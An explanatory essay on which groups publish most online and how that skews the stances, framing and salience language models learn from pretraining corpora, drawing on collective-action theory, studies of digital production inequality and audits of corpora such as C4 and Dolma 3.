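# Who publishes most online, and how that skews the values language models learn from pretraining text

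## How published text becomes a model's values, and what "skewed" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, trillions of words drawn mostly from public web pages. Some of the people and organisations that published those pages had much stronger reasons to do so than others. One hypothesis is that advocates, activists and academics therefore fill more of the corpus than governments and other institutions do, and that models pick up part of their outlook. This hypothesis needs testing, because states also publish, some of them on a huge scale and to persuade, and some of the strongest evidence of influence on models concerns state media.

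### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real documents. This procedure does not label sentences as true, fair or widely believed. If 70% of the text that raises the question of a congestion charge goes on to favour one, a model that predicts well will give a favourable continuation a probability of about 0.7.

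That probability shifts with the likely author, because documents carry clues about who wrote them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which three types of author each write a third of the articles. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the articles the trained network produced were consistent with an A-type author throughout and 33% with a B-type author, close to the mix in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.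 When Andreas set that state to the A-type average, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

The network had learned which opinions go together, and the opening of a text determined whose opinions followed. For an ideal predictor the arithmetic is

p(answer | question) = Σₐ p(a | question) × p(answer | a, question),

where a runs over the kinds of author. The volume that each group publishes enters through the first factor. Suppose campaigners wrote 60% of the text on the congestion charge and favour it in 90% of what they wrote, while everyone else favours it in 40%. A bare question then gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Put the same question under a heading in the style of a transport ministry's annual report, so that the probability of a campaigner falls to 0.1, and the result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

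Real models infer authors less cleanly than this, as Andreas acknowledges, and real authors do not write lists of propositions. Even so, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to today's chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, "the Assistant", which users then talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is.

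### From web crawl to assistant

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for one family of models.

The collection began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, then cut the collection to 9.7 billion. This limits how much weight a publisher can gain by repeating the same text. A press release reprinted word for word on a thousand sites should survive about once, but a thousand differently worded articles with the same argument can all survive.

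One classifier then assigned each page to one of 24 topics, and another, the quality filter, scored it. The team trained the filter to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions over a sample of general web text. The team chose the proportions of the mix by training many very small models on different blends and comparing their results on tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. It also repeated the pages the filter scored highest. In one example, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times.

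These choices were meant to improve the model's capabilities, but they also change whose text it is trained on. Academic PDFs rose from about 10% of the tokens in the cleaned pool to 13.6% in the final mix, while general web pages fell from 87% to 76.1%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this mix produced a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens. The term has no settled meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically one with more specialised data and an intermediate length. About a third of Olmo 3's midtraining text was web pages and PDFs, picked for quality or for scientific content. Most of the rest was code and machine-written material for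 mathematics, question answering and reasoning.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it further using people's rankings of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets a similar result from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model. The Olmo team used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. But nearly all of that data consists of requests and replies, as do users' conversations with the model.

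### Stance, framing and salience

A model's "values" here are tendencies in what it writes, including the positions it takes, how it frames issues and what it emphasizes. Researchers can measure these tendencies, but they cannot inspect a model's convictions, if it has any.

Stance is the position for or against a policy or claim. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, define it as consistency in supporting or opposing something. One of their 239 test statements proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreement counts as support for a larger welfare state. Because a single answer can depend on wording, they gave a model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model takes the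 same side nearly every time, and a score near 0 means that it doesn't consistently take either side. They avoid the word "bias" because readers often take it to mean a fault that needs correcting. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, record separate probabilities for support, neutrality and opposition, which, unlike a single score, distinguish a model that always declines to take sides from one that takes each side half the time.

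Framing is how a text presents an issue. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) adopts the communication scholar Robert Entman's account, in which frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgments and propose remedies. If a factory shuts after a new emissions limit takes effect, the headlines "New rule costs town 400 jobs" and "Plant closes after failing to cut pollution" can both be accurate. The first presents the rule as the cause and suggests repeal as the remedy, while the second presents the plant's own conduct as the cause.

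Salience is whether a consideration comes up at all, how early, and at what length. A model can make a consideration less salient without opposing it. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of open models for the best solutions to climate change, using 64 phrasings with 50 samples of each. The odds of naming renewable energy were about 45 times as high for larger post-trained models as for smaller base models. Post-training also made nuclear energy and social or political approaches less likely to appear.

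An answer can present both sides of a debate and still favor one. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 debate questions to eight models, counted the words given to each argument, and compared the results with a near-balanced list of arguments drawn up by a professional debater. Every model gave more space to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments than expected from the list. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. These results are relative to the list, which shows what arguments can be made on each side, but not how many people make them or how sound they are.

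### Measuring skew

"Skewed" likewise needs a comparison. Let q be a group's share of the text on an issue, and let b be its share under some baseline, meaning the distribution of voices that one takes as the reference. The group's publishing skew is

R = q / b.

The group's share equals its baseline share when R = 1, is three times that when R = 3, and is half that when R = 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that university researchers wrote 40% of a corpus's text about a proposal to close a bay to fishing, fishing businesses wrote 40%, and the fisheries ministry wrote 20%. One baseline for measuring skew is everyone who works in or on the fishery. Another is only the trained fish-stock assessors, many of whom work for the businesses.

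| Group | Share of text (q) | Share of fishery workforce | R | Share of trained assessors | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 40% | 2% | 20 | 40% | 1 |
| Fishing businesses | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 40% | 1 |
| Fisheries ministry | 20% | 3% | 6.7 | 20% | 1 |

If the baseline is the workforce, researchers have twenty times their share of the corpus and the businesses have less than half of theirs. The same corpus is exactly balanced if the baseline is trained assessors. Under a third baseline, legal authority, the ministry might have the entire share, since only it can close the bay. The ministry's R is then 0.2. R is undefined for the other two groups because their b is zero, but the difference q − b can still be calculated.

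Possible baselines include a group's share of the population, its share of the people a decision affects, its share of relevant expertise, its legal authority, and an equal share for every position in the dispute. Choosing the right one is an ethical question that counting documents cannot settle.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much when judging a model's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine early models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, recorded the probability of each answer, and compared the results with the replies of 60 demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 against liberals and 0.66 against very conservative respondents. The researchers treat alignment as relative to a particular group and note that no model could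 match every group at once.

R also depends on the unit of counting and on how the groups are drawn, both of which are chosen before the baseline. In the cleaned Olmo 3 pool, academic PDFs are about 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens, because the average PDF is more than ten times as long as the average web page. Token counts usually reflect exposure in training better, provided they include repeats. The choice of groups matters because R measures a group's share of the text, not what the group argues. If academics split evenly on the bay, a large R for academics need not tilt the corpus towards closure.

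### Three separate questions

The claim that unequal publishing shapes a model's values joins together three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

- Who is in the corpus? An audit of documents can answer this without running a model.
- Does the model follow the corpus? A skewed corpus may leave little trace, and a model may lean for reasons unrelated to how much each group published.
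- Does later training remove the effect? Post-training could cancel a lean that pretraining left behind, preserve it, or add a new one.

Ceron and colleagues address all three. They classified samples of documents from the training data of three model families, compared the stances in the documents with those of the models, and repeated the comparison at successive stages of Olmo 3. Documents and models leaned the same way on most policies. As they note, this is a correlation, so it does not establish that a different corpus would have produced a different model.

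Studies differ on how much pretraining and fine-tuning each shape a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances. When they trained one small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training steps. Training the same model on a different set of examples moved it towards supporting immigration. Standard preference training afterwards changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. Pairs that clearly differed shifted the model. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how 105 models converge on the same short answers, attributes more to pretraining. In the Olmo models it traced, the base model already ranked the common answers high, and fine-tuning made the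 model settle on them.

Both accounts can be true, since fine-tuning may select among tendencies the model learned in pretraining. Comparing base and fine-tuned models is also difficult because base models often don't answer the question, so some of what looks like a change of opinion is the model learning to reply.

### Training and live search

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. The system fetches pages and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. The model uses that text to write its reply, but its parameters do not change. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather text that may go into training, and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search results. A website can allow one and block the other. If it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so a website cannot tell from a crawler's visit alone how its text will be used.

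Published text can affect a chatbot's answers much sooner through search than through training. A new page can alter a searched answer within a day or so, and its influence ends when the search engine stops returning it. To affect the model's parameters, the page must be crawled, pass the filters and be included in a training run. The web data for the Olmo 3 models, which came out in late 2025, stopped at the end of 2024. Whatever a model learns in training stays in every copy, with or without a search tool. An investigator who finds a chatbot repeating a group's claims can therefore ask again with search switched off. If the claims persist, training is the likelier source. If they vanish, the chatbot was probably relaying pages it had just retrieved, though the model's own tendencies can still affect which parts it passes on. Discussing their climate results, Peter and colleagues say that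 retrieval might change which solutions a chatbot mentions, but that a model's tendency to leave some out can persist even when the retrieved pages include them.

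## Theory: why some groups publish more than others

People can care about an issue without publishing anything about it. Whether they write depends on what they personally gain from writing and what they must give up to do it, and both differ widely between groups.

### The free-rider problem

The usual starting point is the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book on collective action. Olson (2008) restates its argument in a dictionary entry, *collective action*, using the example of farmers who would all benefit from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farmer who pays dues to a lobbying organisation gets the same higher price as one who doesn't, and one farmer's dues almost never decide whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay. The incentive to contribute weakens as the group grows. In a group of ten identical members, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting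 benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth. Ostrom records that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Writing poses the same problem. A purely self-interested person publishes a document if

Δ × b + v > c,

where b is what the writer personally has at stake, Δ is how much the document changes the chance of winning, v is any private reward for writing (pay, reputation, enjoyment) and c is the cost in time, money and risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposed ban on wood-burning stoves would cost each of a million owners $200. An article that makes the ban less likely by one chance in 100,000 is worth $2,000 to the owners together, which would easily justify an evening's work. It is worth 0.2 cents to the owner who writes it. To a manufacturer that would lose $50 million, the same article is worth $500, enough to pay someone to write it.

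Olson argues that groups can act if they are small or if they have "selective incentives", rewards and penalties that depend on whether the individual contributed. For example, some unions make membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay their members, and medical and legal associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance. Such rewards raise v in the inequality above. For publishing, they include a campaigner's salary or a researcher's promotion. Olson observes that well-established and well-educated groups have more of these rewards to offer than consumers, the unemployed or the poor, so he expects collective action on the whole to favour the establishment.

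Taken literally, the thesis is too strong, because volunteers write Wikipedia and answer strangers' questions on forums for no money. But they too get something out of it, such as enjoyment or standing among their peers, and only people with the time and confidence to write get those rewards.

### What each group gains and risks

Advocacy organisations publish to persuade people and to show donors what their money pays for, so a report can raise funds even if it changes no one's mind. They want as many readers as possible and seldom charge for their text. They still face Olson's free-rider problem, since people can enjoy a cleaner river without donating to the group that campaigned for it, and many causes never have paid staff.

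Universities hire and promote academics largely on what they have published, whether or not anyone outside their field reads it. This produces a lot of text on subjects that nobody is campaigning about. Subscription journals keep some of it behind paywalls, though many researchers also post free copies.

Firms write at length about their products, and about policy when a regulation threatens them. They have good reason to keep quiet about much else, because competitors can use what they reveal and opponents can quote it in court. A firm with access to officials can also make its case in a meeting and leave no public text.

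Governments have legal duties to publish laws, budgets and statistics, and politicians want voters to hear about their achievements. Other laws forbid officials to disclose security matters or personal records, and most internal argument over a policy stays in unpublished memos. Ministries therefore tend to publish decisions without the disagreement that preceded them. Some governments also shape what other people publish. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025), a lecture on AI and cultural power, describes Ifat Gazia's research on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Censorship removes Uyghur voices from the internet, and video bloggers fill what would otherwise be a noticeable gap by repeating the Chinese government's account of the region.

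Many people, such as the stove owners, have only a small stake. They vote, answer polls and complain to their neighbours, none of which produces much text. The few who do write may be unusually angry or affected, so what they write can be a poor guide to what the rest think.

### Who speaks, offline and online

Olson's argument gives the advantage to small groups with large stakes, which are often industries, so it doesn't predict that activists will dominate. American lobbying data fit this. *Unequal Citizen Voice and the Broken Promise of American Democracy* (Schlozman, Verba and Brady) summarises a database of some 35,000 organisations active in US politics over 25 years. Organisations representing business accounted for 72% of Washington lobbying spending, public interest advocates for 2%, unions for 1%, and groups speaking for the poor or for social programmes for less than 1%. Apart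 from unions, no occupational association represented ordinary workers such as receptionists or parking attendants.

Business's share of this spending is a poor guide to its share of a pretraining corpus because much lobbying takes place in private.

The same researchers found a similar bias among individuals, and recruitment can increase it. Organisers approach people who are likely to agree and to be effective, such as those who can write a compelling email. The richest fifth of Americans gave 60% of the money in political donations that someone had asked for, compared with a third of the money in unprompted donations. *Who Speaks?* (Schlozman, Verba and Brady, 2011) used a national survey from August 2008 and found that the internet had brought little change in how closely political participation followed income and education, even after allowing for who was online. Young adults, who usually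 participate less, had narrowed the gap because they were more at ease with the technology.

Participation includes donating and signing petitions, which add no text to a corpus. In *The digital production gap*, the sociologist Jen Schradie (2011) measured who makes online content, using surveys of about 40,000 American adults between 2000 and 2008. The study covered ten activities, from blogging and building websites to posting in discussion forums. According to a university announcement of the results, *New study finds elite viewpoints dominate online content* (Anwar, 2011), college graduates were 1.5 times as likely to blog as people whose education ended with high school, twice as likely to post photos and videos, and three times as likely to post a rating or comment.

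*La brecha productiva* (Schradie, 2017), a later Spanish adaptation of the study, reports that most of the activities involved fewer than a tenth of adults. Education predicted them better than income did, and people with internet access both at home and at work were more likely to do eight of the ten. Videos, chat rooms and avatars were partial exceptions to the pattern. The surveys asked only whether someone had ever done an activity, so a person who blogged once counted the same as one who blogged daily, though the daily blogger may contribute a thousand times as much text to a corpus. Schradie notes that only 2% of people who take part in web message boards post regularly.

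Blank, a critic of this research, points out that the surveys never asked people who were offline the questions about content, and suspects that Schradie counted them all as non-producers. Her main result still holds, because she also found the gap among internet users alone. But it may not hold for every kind of content or in every country. In Britain, people of higher status were more likely to create political content but not other kinds. Disadvantaged groups also don't always publish less. *The AI Gap and Digital Production Inequality* reports Schradie's finding that Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to be online, but those who were online were more likely to blog.

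### Which activists publish most

Organisations produce much of the text on political issues. *This is (Not) What Democracy Looks Like* (Schradie, 2014) compares all 34 groups active on one question in North Carolina, whether public employees should have the right to bargain collectively. They ranged from unions and civil rights organisations to conservative think tanks and local groups in the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against taxes and government spending. Research on online activism tends to pick movements because they are conspicuous online, and including every group on an issue avoids that flaw.

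Schradie's team collected more than 60,000 tweets, Facebook posts and website measurements. They scored each group on how much it had built up its website and social media accounts and kept them active ("development"), how open it had made them to participation, and how many people took part. The overall score combines all three, but development comes closest to measuring how much a group publishes. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the groups' scores vary.

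| Higher-scoring groups | Lower-scoring groups | Gap in overall score | Gap in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle- and upper-class members | Working-class members | 1.56 | 1.34 |
| Advocacy organisations | Membership organisations | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| More hierarchical | Less hierarchical | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Political right | Political left | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Reformist (mainly lobbying) | Radical (mainly protest) | 0.66 | 0.52 |

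Four of the five working-class groups were not on Twitter, and the fifth posted one tweet out of roughly 23,000. In Schradie's interviews, activists explained why. Some had to hand over their phones at the start of a shift or worked two or three jobs. Others were skilled at using the internet but still said they were not "computer people". Some Black university janitors had found nooses at work after they began to organise a union, and they feared losing their jobs or worse if they spoke up online. For these activists, c, the cost of writing, was far higher than the price of an internet connection.

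Hierarchical groups had the staff and routines to keep posting. Schradie also argues that conservative groups saw spreading the truth as central to their work, which suited the internet, while radical left-wing groups treated the internet as one organising tool among several. This goes against the assumption that left-wing activists dominate online. Groups that lobbied also scored higher than groups that protested, which is evidence against the idea that outsiders publish more because they lack access to power.

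The left-right result is less secure than the class result. None of the working-class groups was on the right, so class accounts for some of the right's lead. Among groups of mixed class, there was no gap between left and right. The study covers one dispute in one state in the early 2010s, when the Tea Party was near its height. Much of what it counted was on Facebook and Twitter, which public web crawls cover less than ordinary websites. On websites alone, the right's lead was 0.54, too small to rule out chance with so few groups.

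Zuckerman looks at individual writers and reaches a different view of who fills the corpus. He argues that models have absorbed the values of Wikipedia editors, bloggers, forum users, reporters and academics. Several studies find a leftward slant in models, and he mentions the common explanation that many journalists and academics are left of centre. Twenty years of posts on his personal blog supplied about 400,000 tokens to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages widely used for training, which made the blog its 42,458th largest source. His account is compatible with Schradie's, because conservative organisations can out-publish progressive ones on a labour dispute while the much larger body of journalism, scholarship and reference writing leans left. Both accounts imply that working-class writers are scarce in the corpus.

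### A simple model of a group's share

These incentives affect different steps between having an opinion and appearing in a corpus. Five factors cover most of them. The surviving text from a group is

T = N × d × w × a × s,

where N is the number of members, d the documents each writes on average, w the words per document, a the fraction of those words that anyone can read openly, and s the fraction of the open text that survives filtering. The group's share of the corpus on that issue is its T divided by the sum of T over all groups.

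The invented numbers below continue the earlier example of the ban on wood-burning stoves. They cover what a clean-air campaign, the environment ministry and the stove owners wrote about the ban in one year.

| | Campaign group | Ministry | Stove owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (N) | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Documents per member (d) | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Words per document (w) | 800 | 4,000 | 100 |
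| Openly readable (a) | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Survives filters (s) | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Words in corpus (T) | 720,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of corpus | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The campaigners are 0.02% of the people but write 60% of the surviving text. Their publishing skew R, which is their share of the text divided by their share of the people, is about 3,000, while the owners' is 0.13.

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one doubles a group's text. The factors that vary most between groups matter most. The owners outnumber the campaigners 5,000 to 1, but each campaigner writes 500 times as many documents. The campaigners' documents are also eight times as long, and their advantages in openness and filtering are each a little over twofold. The difference in documents per member therefore does the most to offset the owners' larger population. If one owner in five wrote something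 instead of one in fifty, the owners' share of the text would rise from 13% to 61%. If instead their documents were as open and as likely to survive filtering as the campaigners', it would rise to 46%.

The ministry's share of the corpus depends mainly on secrecy. The ministry writes five times as many words as the campaign but does not publish 90% of them. If it published everything, its share would rise from 27% to 78%. A freedom-of-information law that put internal papers online could therefore change the corpus more than years of campaigning.

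A government whose ministries are secretive can still publish a lot by running a news agency. Suppose that 50 state journalists each wrote 100 articles of 500 words on the ban, all free to read, and that half the text remained after filtering. They would add 1.25 million words, which would make up 51% of the enlarged corpus. In the model, any group that pays people to write a lot and gives the text away gains a larger share, whether or not it is an advocate.

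The model leaves out copying. Newspapers quote press releases, and Wikipedia editors summarise academic papers, so a group's arguments can reach a corpus through other people's documents. The model also treats the factors as independent, although a change in one may affect another. For example, longer documents may be more likely to be paywalled. The values of a and s have to be measured, and corpus audits provide some of them.

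### Once authors know that models learn from them

Until recently, almost nobody published with language models in mind. Writers now know that their text may be used to train one, which gives some of them a new reason to publish and gives others a new reason to stop.

In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who keep their writing offline erase their values, preferences and knowledge from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training, and he posts his code with extensive explanations so that models become more useful to him. He also thinks that early text may matter most, because developers increasingly train models on the output of earlier models, which could pass on what those models first learned. He expects cautious people to withdraw because the risks of writing, such as being identified from one's style, are immediate,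 while the benefits come later.

Gwern Branwen's evidence that one writer can influence language models is anecdotal. He says that models can recognise his anonymous comments and sometimes adopt a "Gwern" persona as a mentor. Another observer attributes this to his early writing about GPT-3, a 2020 model. Few people have written as much about a subject with so little other coverage, and someone adding one more opinion on a widely discussed subject such as gun control should expect much less influence.

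The point about withdrawal is stronger, because each group's share depends on how much the others publish. If the ministry and the stove owners both halved their output, the campaign's share would rise from 60% to 75% even if it published no more than before. Gwern's advice is also likely to appeal most to people who already write easily and care strongly about their views, which would widen the existing gap. Some organisations have begun to publish specifically to reach models.

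Evidence for withdrawal comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free use. In August 2020 it released a dataset describing 25,000 of its images and allowed companies to train AI on it. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared contributors whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. Contributors in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most. New uploads overall became about 5% less varied and 30% less novel, mainly because of who had left rather than changes in individuals' style.

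Unsplash selected the images with a database query for curated nature photographs rather than at random, so the comparison assumes that the two groups of contributors would otherwise have followed similar trends. Photographers may also differ from writers. But the photographers whose work Unsplash had offered for training published less on that site without cutting back on Instagram, and this pattern probably carries over to text.

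Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model what happens when creators write for payment and a single AI company buys their work. Each creator's content is a noisy signal of the best answer to a user's question,

sᵢ = X + εᵢ,

where X is the best answer and εᵢ the creator's error. Effort makes the error smaller but costs the creator something. If the company can take content for free, creators in the model put in no effort and produce nothing.

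Even when copyright forces the company to pay creators, the combined quality of what it buys is only half of what would be best for society. The company sets the price, and creators' work overlaps, so each creator who sells also gives the company part of what the others could offer. If two cooks write up the same stew, the second recipe is worth little to a buyer who has the first. The price is therefore lower when the creators are more alike.

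In an extended version, creators also share a common bias or convention to different degrees:

sᵢ = X + βᵢη + εᵢ.

Here η is the convention and βᵢ is how closely creator i follows it. Creators with a low β supply what the rest do not, but in the model they cut the quality of their work by about half compared with the social optimum, while conventional creators barely change theirs. This happens even though the company does not pay original work at a lower rate. At the social optimum, original creators put in a lot of effort and conventional ones put in little, so underpayment lowers the quality of original work more.

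Farboodi and colleagues describe parts of their analysis as preliminary, and it assumes that creators cannot sell directly to readers and have no motive except payment from the AI company. Leaving out other motives matters most for publishing skew. Donors pay campaigners, universities pay academics and governments pay state journalists, so all three keep writing when the AI company pays nothing. Training on text without payment should therefore drive out people who write for a living before it drives out people who write to persuade. Neither Farboodi and colleagues nor Peukert and colleagues test that prediction, though the strong reaction of professional photographers fits it. A newspaper can block AI crawlers and keep its human readers, which keeps its articles out of the corpus even if its journalists write as much as before. An advocacy group that wants to be heard has good reason to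 leave its site open.

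## Corpus audits: whose text goes in, and what crawling and filtering do to it

Few developers publish their training data, so the evidence on sources comes from open corpora. Researchers have counted the websites that supplied the documents and run samples of pages through common filters to see which pages the filters keep.

### Patents, newspapers and the military

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was an early audit of C4, the cleaned collection of web pages that includes Zuckerman's blog. C4's 156 billion tokens come from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The website with the most text was patents.google.com, and a second patent site was in the top ten. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, a stock-tips site, three publishers of open-access research, and Al Jazeera, a broadcaster that receives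 funding from Qatar's government.

US government (.gov) sites supplied a significant portion of the text. Dodge and colleagues also found military text, which they had not expected. US military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, only about 0.02% of the corpus, and Britain's armed forces and Ministry of Defence supplied another 1.2 million.

Patents show how hard it can be to say who published something. A firm's lawyers write the application, a government office publishes it, and Google hosts it. An auditor could therefore reasonably credit the text to business, to governments or to a technology company. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those are probably machine translations.

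In a sample of 175,000 pages from C4, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the US and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, because many organisations rent space in foreign data centres.

### A corpus from 2025

Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models, draws on a much larger crawl and adds several collections that its makers assembled separately. The table uses Ettinger and colleagues' token counts for the cleaned pool and the training mix. The last column divides a source's tokens in the mix by its tokens in the pool. A value below 1 means the team left out some of the source, and a value above 1 means they trained on its average token more than once.

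| Source | Share of documents in pool | Share of tokens in training mix | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 1.7% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research preprints | 0.04% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

PDFs and preprints together make up 14.5% of the training tokens, so academics have a large presence. Part of the reason is that the developer built a special crawler for PDFs and started it on academic sites and paper repositories. Starting the same crawler on the sites of parliaments and ministries would have produced a different corpus, even if nobody had published any more or less. Within the ordinary web pages, the developer's method for choosing the mix also gave much more weight to science, technology and software.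 Most of this academic text is therefore unlikely to concern anything campaigners and governments argue about.

The team dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. If the crawler did reach official sites, this rule would tend to remove their budgets and statistical releases.

Wikipedia's share of the pretraining text is tiny for such a well-known source, but its content also enters by other routes. Machine-written reading-comprehension exercises based on Wikipedia made up 3% of the midtraining tokens, which is more text than Wikipedia itself contributed to pretraining. Another 5.9% were question-and-answer flashcards made from posts on the discussion site Reddit. So Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users have more influence on the final stages of training than a list of pretraining sources suggests.

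The table has no separate rows for governments, firms or advocacy groups. Most of their text is in the 76.1% that came from web pages.

### Sorting websites by purpose

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined that category in three older corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and the original Dolma. They took the 2,000 websites with the most text in each corpus, 3,950 distinct sites in total, and added 2,000 chosen at random from the sites found in all three. Trained annotators visited each site and recorded its purpose. The researchers then combined the two samples to estimate what share of the tokens came from each type of site.

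| Type of site | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation or personal site | 48.5% ± 13.3 | 57.3% ± 24.2 | 46.3% ± 14.2 |
| Blog | 23.2% ± 11.3 | 16.3% ± 16.0 | 20.1% ± 11.9 |
| News or periodical | 11.5% ± 3.9 | 16.8% ± 10.8 | 22.9% ± 10.9 |
| Academic | 3.1% ± 1.6 | 2.6% ± 1.2 | 3.0% ± 0.7 |
| Government | 0.9% ± 0.9 | 0.9% ± 0.8 | 0.8% ± 0.6 |

A site can have more than one purpose, so the percentages for all types add up to more than 100%. The margins of error are wide because a random sample of 2,000 sites contains few of any rare type. For example, only 1.1% of the sample, or about 22 sites, belonged to governments.

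Academic sites supplied about three times as much text as government sites, which fits the academic half of the hypothesis that academics and advocates crowd out governments. But both shares are small next to those of news, blogs and the sites of organisations and individuals. The half about advocates can't be tested with these figures, because the category "organisation or personal site" includes environmental charities along with dentists, churches and oil companies.

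The government row probably leaves out some of the most persuasive text that states produce, because an annotator would likely label a state news agency as news. Researchers have counted Chinese state text separately.

Other sources suggest the share of official text depends heavily on language and copyright rules. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists europa.eu, the address of the European Union's institutions, among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl in December 2025, alongside eBay, Wikipedia and two blogging services. The EU publishes many of its pages in 24 languages, and a filter for English removes most of those versions. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model trained only on openly licensed text. Legal and legislative documents, which are in the public domain in Brazil, made up 24% of its 20 billion tokens. A developer who worries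 about copyright may therefore end up with far more official text than one who uses web text regardless of its license.

### Text that takes no side

Much official text contains no arguments. A patent describes a valve, a statute sets a speed limit, and a public notice announces a road closure. A group's share of the text on an issue can therefore be very different from its share of the arguments about it.

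Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transport ministry writes 20% of the text about road pricing and takes a side in 5% of what it writes, while a campaign group writes 5% of the text and takes a side in 90% of it. The ministry's advocacy then makes up 1% of all the text on road pricing and the campaign group's makes up 4.5%, even though the group writes only a quarter as much.

Official text that takes no side can still affect framing. If statutes and court notices repeatedly use the phrase "illegal entry", a model learns it as the ordinary way to describe crossing a border without permission. Governments also argue openly for their positions in ministers' speeches, press releases and the case for a new bill. An audit would have to separate these from notices and patents to measure how much government advocacy a corpus contains.

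### How to audit a corpus by interest group

No published audit of a large pretraining corpus appears to sort its text by type of interest group. Two projects have labelled web pages on the necessary scale. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They had a very large model label about 80,000 pages and a smaller one label a million, then trained a small model to imitate those labels. The company Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) by subject, type of page, difficulty and quality, which took 512 processors about a week. Neither project recorded what kind of group published each page, but the same methods could add that label.

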